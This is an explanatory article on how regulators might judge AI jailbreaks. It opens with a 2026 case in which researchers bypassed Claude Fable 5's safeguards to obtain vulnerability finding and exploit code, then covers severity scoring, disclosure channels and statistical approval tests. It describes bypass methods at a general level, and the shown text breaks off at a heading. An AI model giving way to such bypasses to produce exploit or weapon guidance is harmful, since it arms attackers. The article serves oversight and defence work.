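In June 2026 the US government restricted a newly released model after a report of a single bypass. The dispute that followed was about whether the bypass gave attackers any ability they couldn't already get from other models. A regulator who receives such a report has no figures for success rate, time or cost, and may have to decide within hours.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

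Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

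On Friday 12 June officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

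The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies in the group. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

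Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision in a letter seen by Reuters. According to Sobhan's summary in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. None of the three commitments sets a measurable level of resistance to jailbreaks.

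The parties disagree about how serious the bypass was. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic regards this as routine defensive work. In its first statement, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, it called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

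Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to parts of Mythos that threaten national security. An administration official said that other models pose no such threat because they fall short of Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the bypass as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She thought the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. She is an outside expert, but Anthropic gave her the report.

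### What one bypass proves

A working bypass shows that the safeguard can fail, but not how often. A researcher who succeeded on the third prompt and one who succeeded on the thirty-thousandth could file identical reports. Readers also can't tell from either report how many other researchers tried and failed.

A regulator can still measure the reported technique's success rate by having someone try it on requests that the finder did not choose. If it works on 2 of 50 new requests, the gap is probably isolated, but if it works on 45, the developer has a much larger problem. Neither result measures how well the safeguards resist other techniques.

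#### Comparing the output with weaker models

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass added little danger. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that demonstrated the exploit.

This is the right kind of comparison, because the harm from a bypass depends on what the attacker gains over the best alternative. If Haiku 4.5 writes the same code just as readily, an attacker has little reason to use Fable 5. But the result depends on how the tester runs the comparison. Suppose a weaker model finds a vulnerability in 5% of its attempts. It has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, so a tester can say that it "could" find the vulnerability even if Fable 5 finds it every time. The task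 is also much easier for a weaker model if the tester points it to the faulty part of the program. In a fair test, every model gets the same material and the same number of attempts, and the tester records whether the weaker models needed a jailbreak too.

Reproducing the outputs in the report also doesn't show what else the technique could unlock. If Amazon's researchers happened to try it on easy vulnerabilities, every model would match Fable 5 on those, and the comparison would not measure performance on hard ones. A better test would apply the technique to Fable 5 on, say, 50 vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. If Fable 5 found none of them, the rule of three would put its success rate on such vulnerabilities below 6%. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its post does not describe such a test.

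How serious the bypass looks also depends on how it is classified. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. Minor jailbreaks reach only the probably harmless requests that its filters block as a safety margin. Anthropic placed every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in this group. But in a list of cybersecurity uses that it published after restoring access, it classes exploit development as high-risk and says Fable 5 should block it. The exploit code in Amazon's report therefore looks more than minor if judged by type of task, and counts as minor only because weaker models could write it too.

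#### The repair and CAISI's verdict

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This fixed-set figure covers one known technique and offers little evidence about new ones. Anthropic does not give the number of trials, but about 300 trials without a failure would be enough to support the claim with 95% confidence.

This technique may still work for an attacker who repeats it often enough. Anthropic responds that the few replies that get through lack the detail a cyberattacker needs. That claim matters more than the percentage, and an outside expert could check it by reading the replies. Anthropic doesn't report how often the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests.

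Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". A favourable report from CAISI would be valuable evidence, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. But here Anthropic is reporting a verdict in its own favour, and it doesn't say which attacks CAISI tried, how many hours it spent or what failures it found. A regulator should ask CAISI for those details before giving the verdict any weight.

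### The Frontier Model Forum's rating

In June 2026 companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard way to describe severity, so that organisations can decide what to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) provides a standard way to describe the severity of ordinary software flaws.

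In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a similar system, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports in *Explained* that it covers cyber jailbreaks and that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each scale and reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework before that date.

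| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Highly knowledgeable people must steer it | A novice can use it with little effort, and the attack runs automatically |
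| Ease of discovery | Takes very large spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The two capability factors measure severity, and the two ease factors measure likelihood. The framework adds the scores and converts the result into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new cannot get a serious rating, however easy it is to use. The developer's ordinary policies and security procedures should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero.

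#### Anthropic's earlier draft

Anthropic had published its own draft in July, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its four factors are almost the same as the Forum's. Tom's Hardware finds the two documents strikingly similar but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version.

The CJS scale also adds four scores and sorts the total into five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the rater may raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, and a weakness that the developer has no quick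 way to fix.

Anthropic's draft also separates two kinds of skill that a rater could easily confuse. Capability gain concerns expertise in computer security, while ease of weaponisation (the draft's name for ease of deployment) concerns skill in handling language models. A one-sentence jailbreak that anyone can paste would score high on ease of weaponisation. If only a tenth of the resulting exploits work, its capability gain is lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the ones that do.

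The two systems define the highest capability gain differently. Anthropic requires expert-level output or output that greatly speeds up experts' work. The Forum's top score, as Tom's Hardware describes it, is defined by comparing the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A complete jailbreak of a mediocre model could therefore fit the descriptions of both a score of 3 and a score of 0, since the attacker gets everything the model can do but could get the same help from other tools. The final version should state which description takes priority.

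Other scoring systems leave out capability gain altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates

score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × R + 0.30 × F),

where V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects to which the technique can be adapted and F the fidelity of the output. In its worked example, values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.667 and 0.8 give 6.95 out of 10. If the same technique also works on several weaker models, this score goes up. Under the Forum's framework, similar output from weaker models lowers the capability gain. A vendor planning repairs may prefer 0DIN's score, but a regulator who wants to know what one model adds to the danger needs the comparison with existing tools.

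### Scoring two invented bypasses

Suppose someone finds a wording that gets a model to write exploit code for one flaw in one program, and posts that wording on a public forum. Suppose also that a specialist team uses live feedback from the filters to find a technique that unlocks almost everything the unprotected model can do in computer security, much like the jailbreaks the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 Sol. The team tells only the developer.

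| Factor | Narrow bypass | Universal bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1: weaker models write the same code, but less reliably | 3: almost as capable as the unprotected model |
| Capability scope | 0: one flaw in one program | 3: finds vulnerabilities and writes malware |
| Ease of deployment | 1: an experienced user must guide the model | 2: a user with some skill can reuse it |
| Ease of discovery | 3: anyone can find the wording online | 0: discovery took privileged access |
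| Total out of 12 | 5 | 8 |

Two careful raters could disagree about the scores of 1 and 2. Small changes in the facts can also change the assessment. If weaker models wrote the exploit code just as reliably, the narrow bypass would have a capability gain of 0, and its other scores would matter little. If a member of the specialist team published the universal technique, its ease of discovery would rise from 0 to 3 and its total from 8 to 11, even though the model had not changed. An approval lasts for months, so a regulator should also consider what a secret technique's total would be if it leaked.

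Under the framework, the two sides in the Fable 5 case disagreed about the capability gain. On Anthropic's account it was 0, which would have ended the matter. If the bypass reached Mythos-level abilities, as officials believed, the gain was well above 0. Applying the framework could not have settled who was right, but it would have been more useful than a 90-minute ultimatum because it would have led both sides to the same experiment, a comparison of Fable 5 under the bypass with the best other tools on hard tasks.

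### When adding the scores makes sense

The scores are ordinal, so 3 is worse than 2 and 2 is worse than 1, but the steps need not be equal. Adding the scores can give the same total to very different dangers. For example, a public technique that is easy to use but offers little new might score 1 for gain, 1 for scope, 3 for deployment and 3 for discovery, for a total of 8. A universal technique that takes expertise to find and use might also total 8, with scores of 3, 3, 1 and 1.

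Adding the scores is reasonable if each point multiplies expected harm by the same factor. Expected harm is roughly the damage per attack times the number of attacks, and adding exponents is the same as multiplying. If every point on every scale tripled expected harm, both techniques would have an expected harm of 3⁸, or 6,561 units, and equal totals would mean equal danger.

Nobody has shown that a point means the same increase in harm on each scale. Suppose each point of capability gain multiplies the harm by 10 and each point on the other scales doubles it. The easy technique would then cause 10 × 2⁷ = 1,280 units of harm and the universal one 1,000 × 2⁵ = 32,000, or 25 times as much. The special role of capability gain in the Forum's framework should reduce this problem, but we still wouldn't know how much each point adds to the harm. Estimating that would require data on which jailbreaks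 attackers went on to use and what damage they did.

Until such data exist, the four separate scores are more useful than the total. A regulator who sees a 3 for capability gain and a 0 for discovery knows that the developer has time to fix the weakness before many people can exploit it, whereas a total of 8 could come from very different combinations of scores.

### A baseline that moves

Both frameworks measure capability gain relative to the tools available on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects it.

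A moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to repair first, but it can hide a steady rise in danger. Suppose a rater gives a score of 0 to any gain below 10% over the tools already available, and six companies release models one after another, each 9% more capable than the best tool before it. If someone jailbreaks each model completely, every jailbreak scores 0. But the last one gives an attacker about 68% more capability than the tools available at the start did, since 1.09⁶ is about 1.68.

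The baseline also includes models with poor safeguards. As long as attackers can easily jailbreak a capable model such as Grok 4.5 for help with hacking, a bypass of an equally capable competitor adds little to what they can already do, so it scores low. This is fair to the competitor, which did not create the problem. But a government with authority over both companies could require both to improve, so it should also record what each jailbroken model can do in absolute terms.

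For the same reason, scores from different years are not comparable. If the average rating falls between 2026 and 2028, safeguards may have improved or the baseline may have risen. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described its "baselining challenge" as an open question. Raters could make old scores easier to interpret by listing the models and tools they used for comparison, so that others could later rescore the jailbreak against the same list.

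The framework also covers only computer security, where a tester can run an exploit and see whether it works. Testers can't safely do the same with instructions for a biological weapon, so extending the framework to biology will take more than changing the examples.

### Who assigns the score

The companies whose models the framework will judge also control the body that wrote it. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page. Developers have knowledge that outsiders lack, partly because only they can normally run a commercial model without its safeguards, which a rater needs to do before giving a 3 for capability gain. But developers also have a reason to score their own failures low. Anthropic's rule against lowering a rating does not prevent this, because a rater who starts by scoring capability gain as zero never calculates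 a total.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers currently grade reports against rubrics that are often secret and differ between companies. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. They write that developers dispute even FAR.AI's severity judgements and decide by themselves when to fix a problem. FAR.AI could gain from wider outside testing, but many of the rules that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise are published, so readers can check them.

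One recommendation is that developers publish their rubrics and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer should need its leadership's approval to override the expert, and any override should appear in published statistics.

### Bypasses that nobody reports

A bypass can be rated for severity only if somebody reports it. Amazon could call the White House, but an independent researcher often has nobody to report to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

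Google has argued against special programmes for reporting jailbreaks because fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that fixes need long-term work, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried the buttons and found that they could complain about a single answer but had no way to describe a technique.

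Researchers who do have a reporting channel may have to sign a confidentiality agreement to use it. The biology and chemistry programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic require one. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. A participant who finds that the same technique works on another company's model may not be free to warn that company, and a regulator may never hear of it. Some confidentiality is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. The usual practice in software security is an embargo of a few months, during which researchers can still warn other affected companies privately.

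Legal risk can discourage researchers from testing models and developers from documenting weaknesses. Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and the legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. A developer may worry that a written record of a known weakness will help someone sue it for negligence.

These barriers make a low number of reports hard to interpret. Suppose five people independently find a serious bypass, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that the developer hears from none of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A developer that tells a regulator it has received no reports of serious jailbreaks should therefore explain how an outsider could have submitted one of these reports.

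After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. The channel avoids several of these problems. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the channel does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

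In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by one rubric and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. Software security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the center's existing process, but developers can still choose not to take part.

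## Designing the approval test and keeping its result valid

An approval test combines the measures described so far into one procedure for deciding whether a developer may release a model. The regulator first writes down what counts as passing. A fixed set of attacks then screens out the weakest models with little effort, and independent teams that adapt their attacks test the rest. The calculations below take as given how much risk a society should tolerate, which is a separate question.

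### Fixing the rule before anyone attacks

The approval rule should specify the attacker, the kind of help the safeguards must withhold, the share of requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal, the number of expert hours, and how many bypasses count as failure. It should also limit how often the service may refuse harmless requests, or a developer could pass with a service that refuses nearly everything.

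The regulator should also choose the grader in advance, because a developer who could choose it afterwards could pick the one that missed the most jailbreaks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automatic graders with human labels. Even graders that ran on the same language model differed substantially in how well they agreed with those labels.

A company's safety policy may not contain such a rule, so the regulator should check what the policy commits the company to. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

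The rule should also state what happens after a failure. Nobody had agreed on this in the Claude Fable 5 case, and SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally.

### Rejecting weak systems cheaply

A fixed attack set is a good first stage because a failure on it is much more informative than a pass. The set must include jailbreak attempts, not just plain requests, because two systems with similar scores on plain requests can differ substantially in how easily an attacker gets past their safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats safety on plain requests and robustness to jailbreaks as separate properties for this reason.

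The screen saves money even if it catches only some of the weak systems. Timm and colleagues spent about $3,650 in fees on their random search of Grok 4.5, while 300 hours of expert work would cost $60,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. If four of ten applicants fail a $4,000 screen, the regulator spends $40,000 on screening and saves $240,000 on expert work.

The same stage can measure refusals of harmless requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a biology benchmark that tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether it answers safe ones.

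### A pass rule of 300 expert hours

Consider a rule under which a system passes if expert teams find no universal jailbreak in 300 hours. Under the constant-hazard model, a system with a mean time to bypass of M hours passes a test of T hours with probability

P(pass) = e^(−T/M).

| Length of test | Mean of 50 hours | Mean of 300 hours | Mean of 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 14% | 72% | 97% |
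| **300 hours** | **0.25%** | **37%** | **90%** |
| 1,000 hours | Practically 0% | 4% | 72% |
| 3,000 hours | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 37% |

The 300-hour test rejects nearly every system with a mean time to bypass of 50 hours. Whether it is long enough depends on the mean the regulator requires. If a mean of 3,000 hours is strong enough and a mean of 300 is too weak, the test wrongly approves 37% of the weak systems and wrongly rejects 10% of the strong ones. A 1,000-hour test wrongly approves only 4% of the weak systems but wrongly rejects 28% of the strong ones. As long as a single bypass counts as failure, changing the test's length reduces one error only by increasing the other.

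#### Choosing the number of hours

The costs of the two errors determine how long the test should be. As before, let A be the cost of approving a weak safeguard and R the cost of rejecting a sound one. Let w be the probability, before the test, that the system is weak. After a clean test, approval has the lower expected cost only if

T > ln[(A/R) × w/(1 − w)] / (1/M_weak − 1/M_strong).

If the means are 300 hours for a weak system and 3,000 hours for a strong one, the denominator is 0.003. If the two are equally likely initially and a wrong approval is four times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the test must last about 462 hours. A clean test of 300 hours would leave a 29% probability that the system is weak, above the 20% limit for that harm ratio. If a wrong approval is 99 times as harmful, the test must last about 1,532 hours, and a strong system would pass it only 60% of the time.

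A regulator can improve the test by making it longer and allowing one bypass. The chance that testers find at most one bypass in T hours is e^(−T/M) × (1 + T/M).

| Rule | Weak systems wrongly approved | Strong systems wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass in 900 hours | 5% | 26% |
| At most one bypass in 1,420 hours | 5% | 8% |

The extra 520 hours would cost about $104,000 at the same assumed wage, little compared with the revenue a developer loses when a regulator wrongly rejects its model. The calculation assumes the developer leaves the system unchanged until the test ends and testers don't count a variant of the first bypass as a second one. The developer would still have to fix the bypass before release.

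#### When the teams are weaker than real attackers

The table assumes that test teams find bypasses as fast as the attackers in the claim. If those attackers work five times as fast, a system that they break in 50 hours on average takes the test teams 250 hours. It then passes the 300-hour test 30% of the time instead of 0.25%.

A regulator who knew the ratio could multiply the testing hours by five. But extra hours don't help if attackers have a method the team would never think of. This is one reason to hire several teams and check them on systems with known weaknesses. Teams can also be stronger than the attackers, for example because they see the filters' verdicts. If a team finds jailbreaks twice as fast as attackers do, a system that takes attackers 3,000 hours on average to jailbreak passes 82% of the time instead of 90%.

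AISI's experts needed about six or seven hours to break some recent leading models, so most models on the market would probably fail a 300-hour rule if a similar team tested them. A regulator who finds that unacceptable can narrow the claim to amateur attackers, or approve the model only for vetted users. Hiring a weaker team while keeping the original claim would only hide how quickly experts can break the models.

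### Running the adaptive test

Independent testing requires access, which others may withhold. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes reports that the White House asked both companies in September 2026 not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Earlier that month, AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it. A regulator with legal powers can refuse approval until its chosen teams have had their allotted testing time, but one that relies on goodwill needs a second team that is likely to be given access.

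The time before release may also be short. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), a US order of 2 June asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A full-time tester works about 170 hours in 30 days, so a 300-hour test would need two testers and a 3,000-hour test would need about 18. Few people have the necessary skill, so a regulator may have to choose between a shorter test and a later release.

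#### Testing what users will get

The teams should attack the complete service, with the filters and settings that customers will use. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models for biological risks, follows AEF-1, a shared standard for independent evaluators. SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the planned deployment, including tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without filters or safety training, to learn what the model could do if someone got past them.

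Developers often change a service between the last test and the release. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.5, and AISI could not check the final version. An approval should take effect only after a team repeats some known attacks on the live service. This short check can't find new weaknesses, but it does reveal whether someone forgot to switch on a filter.

#### Reporting the result with bounds

If a 300-hour test finds no bypass, the rule of three shows with 95% confidence only that the mean time to bypass is at least 100 hours. At $200 an hour, the corresponding lower bound on the mean cost of a bypass is $20,000, plus the fees the developer charges for requests.

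That falls short of the $30,000 available to the novice in the threat model of Clymer and colleagues. With $30,000, the novice could hire a similar expert for 150 hours, and if the true mean were 100 hours, the expert would have a 78% chance of succeeding. The regulator should publish this bound next to the word "passed".

### Three proposals for turning results into a decision

#### GovAI's common standard for biology

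In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, GovAI makes seven recommendations, grouped under four principles.

| Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Comparability (recommendations 1 and 2) | Report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, with the rate of wrongly blocked benign prompts. Report in a standard way how easily users can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do |
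| Deployment (3) | Report on each major configuration of the service |
| Change over time (4 and 5) | Specify how requirements tighten as a model gives more help with biology, even within one capability tier. Report how they reassess safeguards after new findings |
| Legitimate science (6 and 7) | Introduce access programmes for vetted researchers, with extra oversight wherever they relax restrictions |

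GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" rather than converting red-team results into a probability of harm. The levels would combine results for the whole set of safeguards and indicate which threat actors they are adequate against. This would suit a regulator who has to approve a model for a particular group of users.

The levels are only a sketch, and GovAI states that its recommendations are not a complete roadmap. A composite has the same weakness as a total severity score. Excellent filters could offset poor identity checks and produce a respectable level, even though an attacker needs to beat only the weaker of the two if it offers a complete way in. Setting a minimum for each component would prevent this. Shared benchmarks become less useful as developers train on them, so the standard would also need hidden attacks. A model can also improve in biology while remaining weak elsewhere.

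#### AISI's five steps

AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template of questions for developers. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that a developer take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom.
2. List the safeguards it plans to use.
3. Document evidence that they work, such as red-team results and tests on fixed sets.
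4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, and write a justification.

Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's evidence. The institute also wants developers to show the justification to relevant third parties and potentially publish a redacted version.

This process uses red-team results to support a written argument, so the same five steps work for biology, computer security or any other threat. But it doesn't set a passing threshold, so one developer could complete every step and declare 10 expert hours sufficient, while another could require 1,000. The developer also makes the final decision, although it gains from a release. A regulator who adopts the process should therefore set the requirement in step 1 and make the decision in step 5.

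AISI addressed the missing threshold a few months later in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The paper discusses which measures to use and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk, and presents the example safety case as one possible answer.

#### The example safety case

Clymer and colleagues produce a risk figure. For each member of their red team, a curve shows how many harmful requests that person has got answered after a given time spent evading the safeguards. The developer combines these curves, extends them beyond the end of the test and feeds them into what the paper calls an uplift model.

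The uplift model treats safeguards purely as a delay. Let p(t) be the chance that an attacker who spends time t on a project succeeds. With an unprotected assistant, an attacker who makes Q requests a day takes r/Q days to make r of them. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success later, and some attackers give up before then. Annual risk is

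risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage per success and f(t) the distribution of how long attackers persist. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all.

An invented example shows how this works. Fifty people a year attempt a project, and those who complete it succeed 5% of the time.

| | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
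|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.05 |
| Unprotected assistant | 100 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Protected assistant | 150 | 8% | 0.20 |

The safeguards reduce the successes the assistant adds from 0.45 to 0.15 a year, which removes two thirds of the added risk. But if 16% of attackers would persist for 150 days, the protected assistant adds 0.35 successes a year and the safeguards remove only 22%. The red team measured the same 50-day delay in both cases, so the difference comes from an expert's guess about how long attackers would persist.

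Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can make each assumption cautious, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The model also considers only novices who follow one route to harm. The argument is hard to make where an attacker needs only a few answers, or where there are many routes to harm, because no list of test requests would represent them all.

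Despite these problems, the model makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. A regulator and a developer who reach different risk figures can check whether they differ about the number of attackers, their persistence or the delay, though a red team can settle only a dispute about the delay.

### How developers can game the test

#### Reporting only the good results

A developer could commission five teams for 300 hours each and submit only the most favorable result. If the system is weak, with a mean time to bypass of 300 hours, at least one team would find no bypass 90% of the time. All five teams would find none in their combined 1,500 hours only 0.7% of the time.

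The regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to register every test before it starts and to report all of them. A standard list of what to report would also help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three developers' reports with STREAM, a standard that lists the information outsiders need to review tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A similar list for safeguard tests could include every team, its hours and access, and all the bypasses it found.

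Even a complete list of tests can mislead if the developer chose convenient attacks. AISI published a case study in November 2026 on how the choice of attack policies can make evaluations of monitors misleading.

#### Testing until the system passes

A weak system can also pass by luck if its developer is allowed to repeat the test. With three attempts at the 300-hour test, the same weak system passes at least once 75% of the time, even if the developer changes nothing between attempts.

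A regulator can allow for repeated attempts by making each test longer. To keep the total chance of a wrong approval at 5% over three attempts, the chance on each attempt can be only 1.7%. That requires about 1,220 hours per attempt, compared with 900 if only one attempt is allowed. The regulator should also keep earlier failures on the record, because they are evidence about the developer's safeguards even after a repair.

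#### Patching only what the testers found

A system might have 20 separate weaknesses, each equally hard to find, and a mean time to the first bypass of 300 hours. If the testers find one and the developer fixes it, the mean rises to about 316 hours. The system would then pass every time if the regulator only repeated the old attack, but its chance of passing a new 300-hour test would rise only from 37% to 39%.

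A retest therefore needs a new search, preferably by people who did not take part in the first. Clymer and colleagues suggest another check for developers that patch quickly. Whenever a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several variations of it and gives each to a different tester. If most of the variations still work after the patch, the developer has blocked one wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

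They also allow the developer to use the red team's successful attacks in its ordinary patching, but not to otherwise train its safeguards on the team's queries. Such training could make the safeguards better at stopping this team than at stopping other attackers.

#### Paying the testers

A team that hopes for another contract may not try its hardest. If it is half as effective as usual, 300 recorded hours are equivalent to only 150 normal ones, and a system with a mean of 300 hours passes 61% of the time instead of 37%.

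Clymer and colleagues want testers to hold no shares in the developer. Contractors would get a flat wage plus a bonus for increasing the estimated risk, and participants in a public bounty would get paid only for success. The developer would drop contractors who do much worse than the other contractors, so nobody would lose work merely because a safeguard is strong.

The developer still hires the teams under this arrangement. The regulator could instead collect a fee from every applicant, choose the teams itself and pay them, so that a team's next contract doesn't depend on the company whose model it breaks.

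### When a result expires

A valid pass applies to one version of a service at one time, and it can quickly go out of date. Timm and colleagues tested SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July. Between the two tests, the number of universal jailbreaks found with expert guidance in biology fell from ten to none, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed comparable or rose.

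The change in biology is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two versions were equally robust and the ten combinations behaved independently, all ten would work only on the older version in about 1 in 1,000 tests. The combinations share techniques, so the true probability is higher. The two tests also had different limits on answer length, but Timm and colleagues found possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

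A regulator who had rejected Grok 4.3 for biology would have needed to reconsider within weeks, because the newer version was better in that domain. It was not better in the other four. An approval should therefore name both the version and the domain, and a new version should be retested on the fixed set in every domain before the regulator decides which expert tests to repeat.

#### Events that should trigger a retest

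AISI's fourth step includes regular reassessment, but retesting only on a fixed schedule is too slow. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives several reasons to test again, including a new service that lets customers retrain the model, new software for building agents and new ways around safeguards. Based on these reasons and the evidence in earlier sections, a regulator could use the following list to decide when to retest.

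| Event | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model version or replaces a filter | The fixed set in all domains, then expert tests |
| The developer adds tools, a retraining service or another route to the model | The new route, with an adaptive team |
| The developer loosens a filter to reduce wrong refusals | The domains that the filter protects |
| Someone publishes a new method of attack | The current service, with that method |
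| Someone reports a valid universal jailbreak | The repair, with variations and a new search |
| The model becomes more capable in a dangerous domain | The whole claim, possibly with a higher bar |

AISI's announcement of Boundary Point Jailbreaking in February 2026 is an example of the fourth event. A clean result from January was still a correct record of what testers had tried, but it no longer covered the best available automated attack. Severity ratings also go out of date, because they depend on what other tools can do.

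In a retest, testers who have seen the questions before may already know the answers, so they could spot errors by the model that a novice would miss. Clymer and colleagues discuss giving every tester the answers from the start, which makes the test stricter than real conditions but equally strict each time.

### Measures for the months after release

Between retests, a regulator can track three figures from the live service: valid jailbreak reports per month, the time the developer takes to detect each jailbreak, and the time the developer takes to fix it. Clymer and colleagues propose continuous red teaming during deployment, in which testers also search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would.

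#### Valid reports per month

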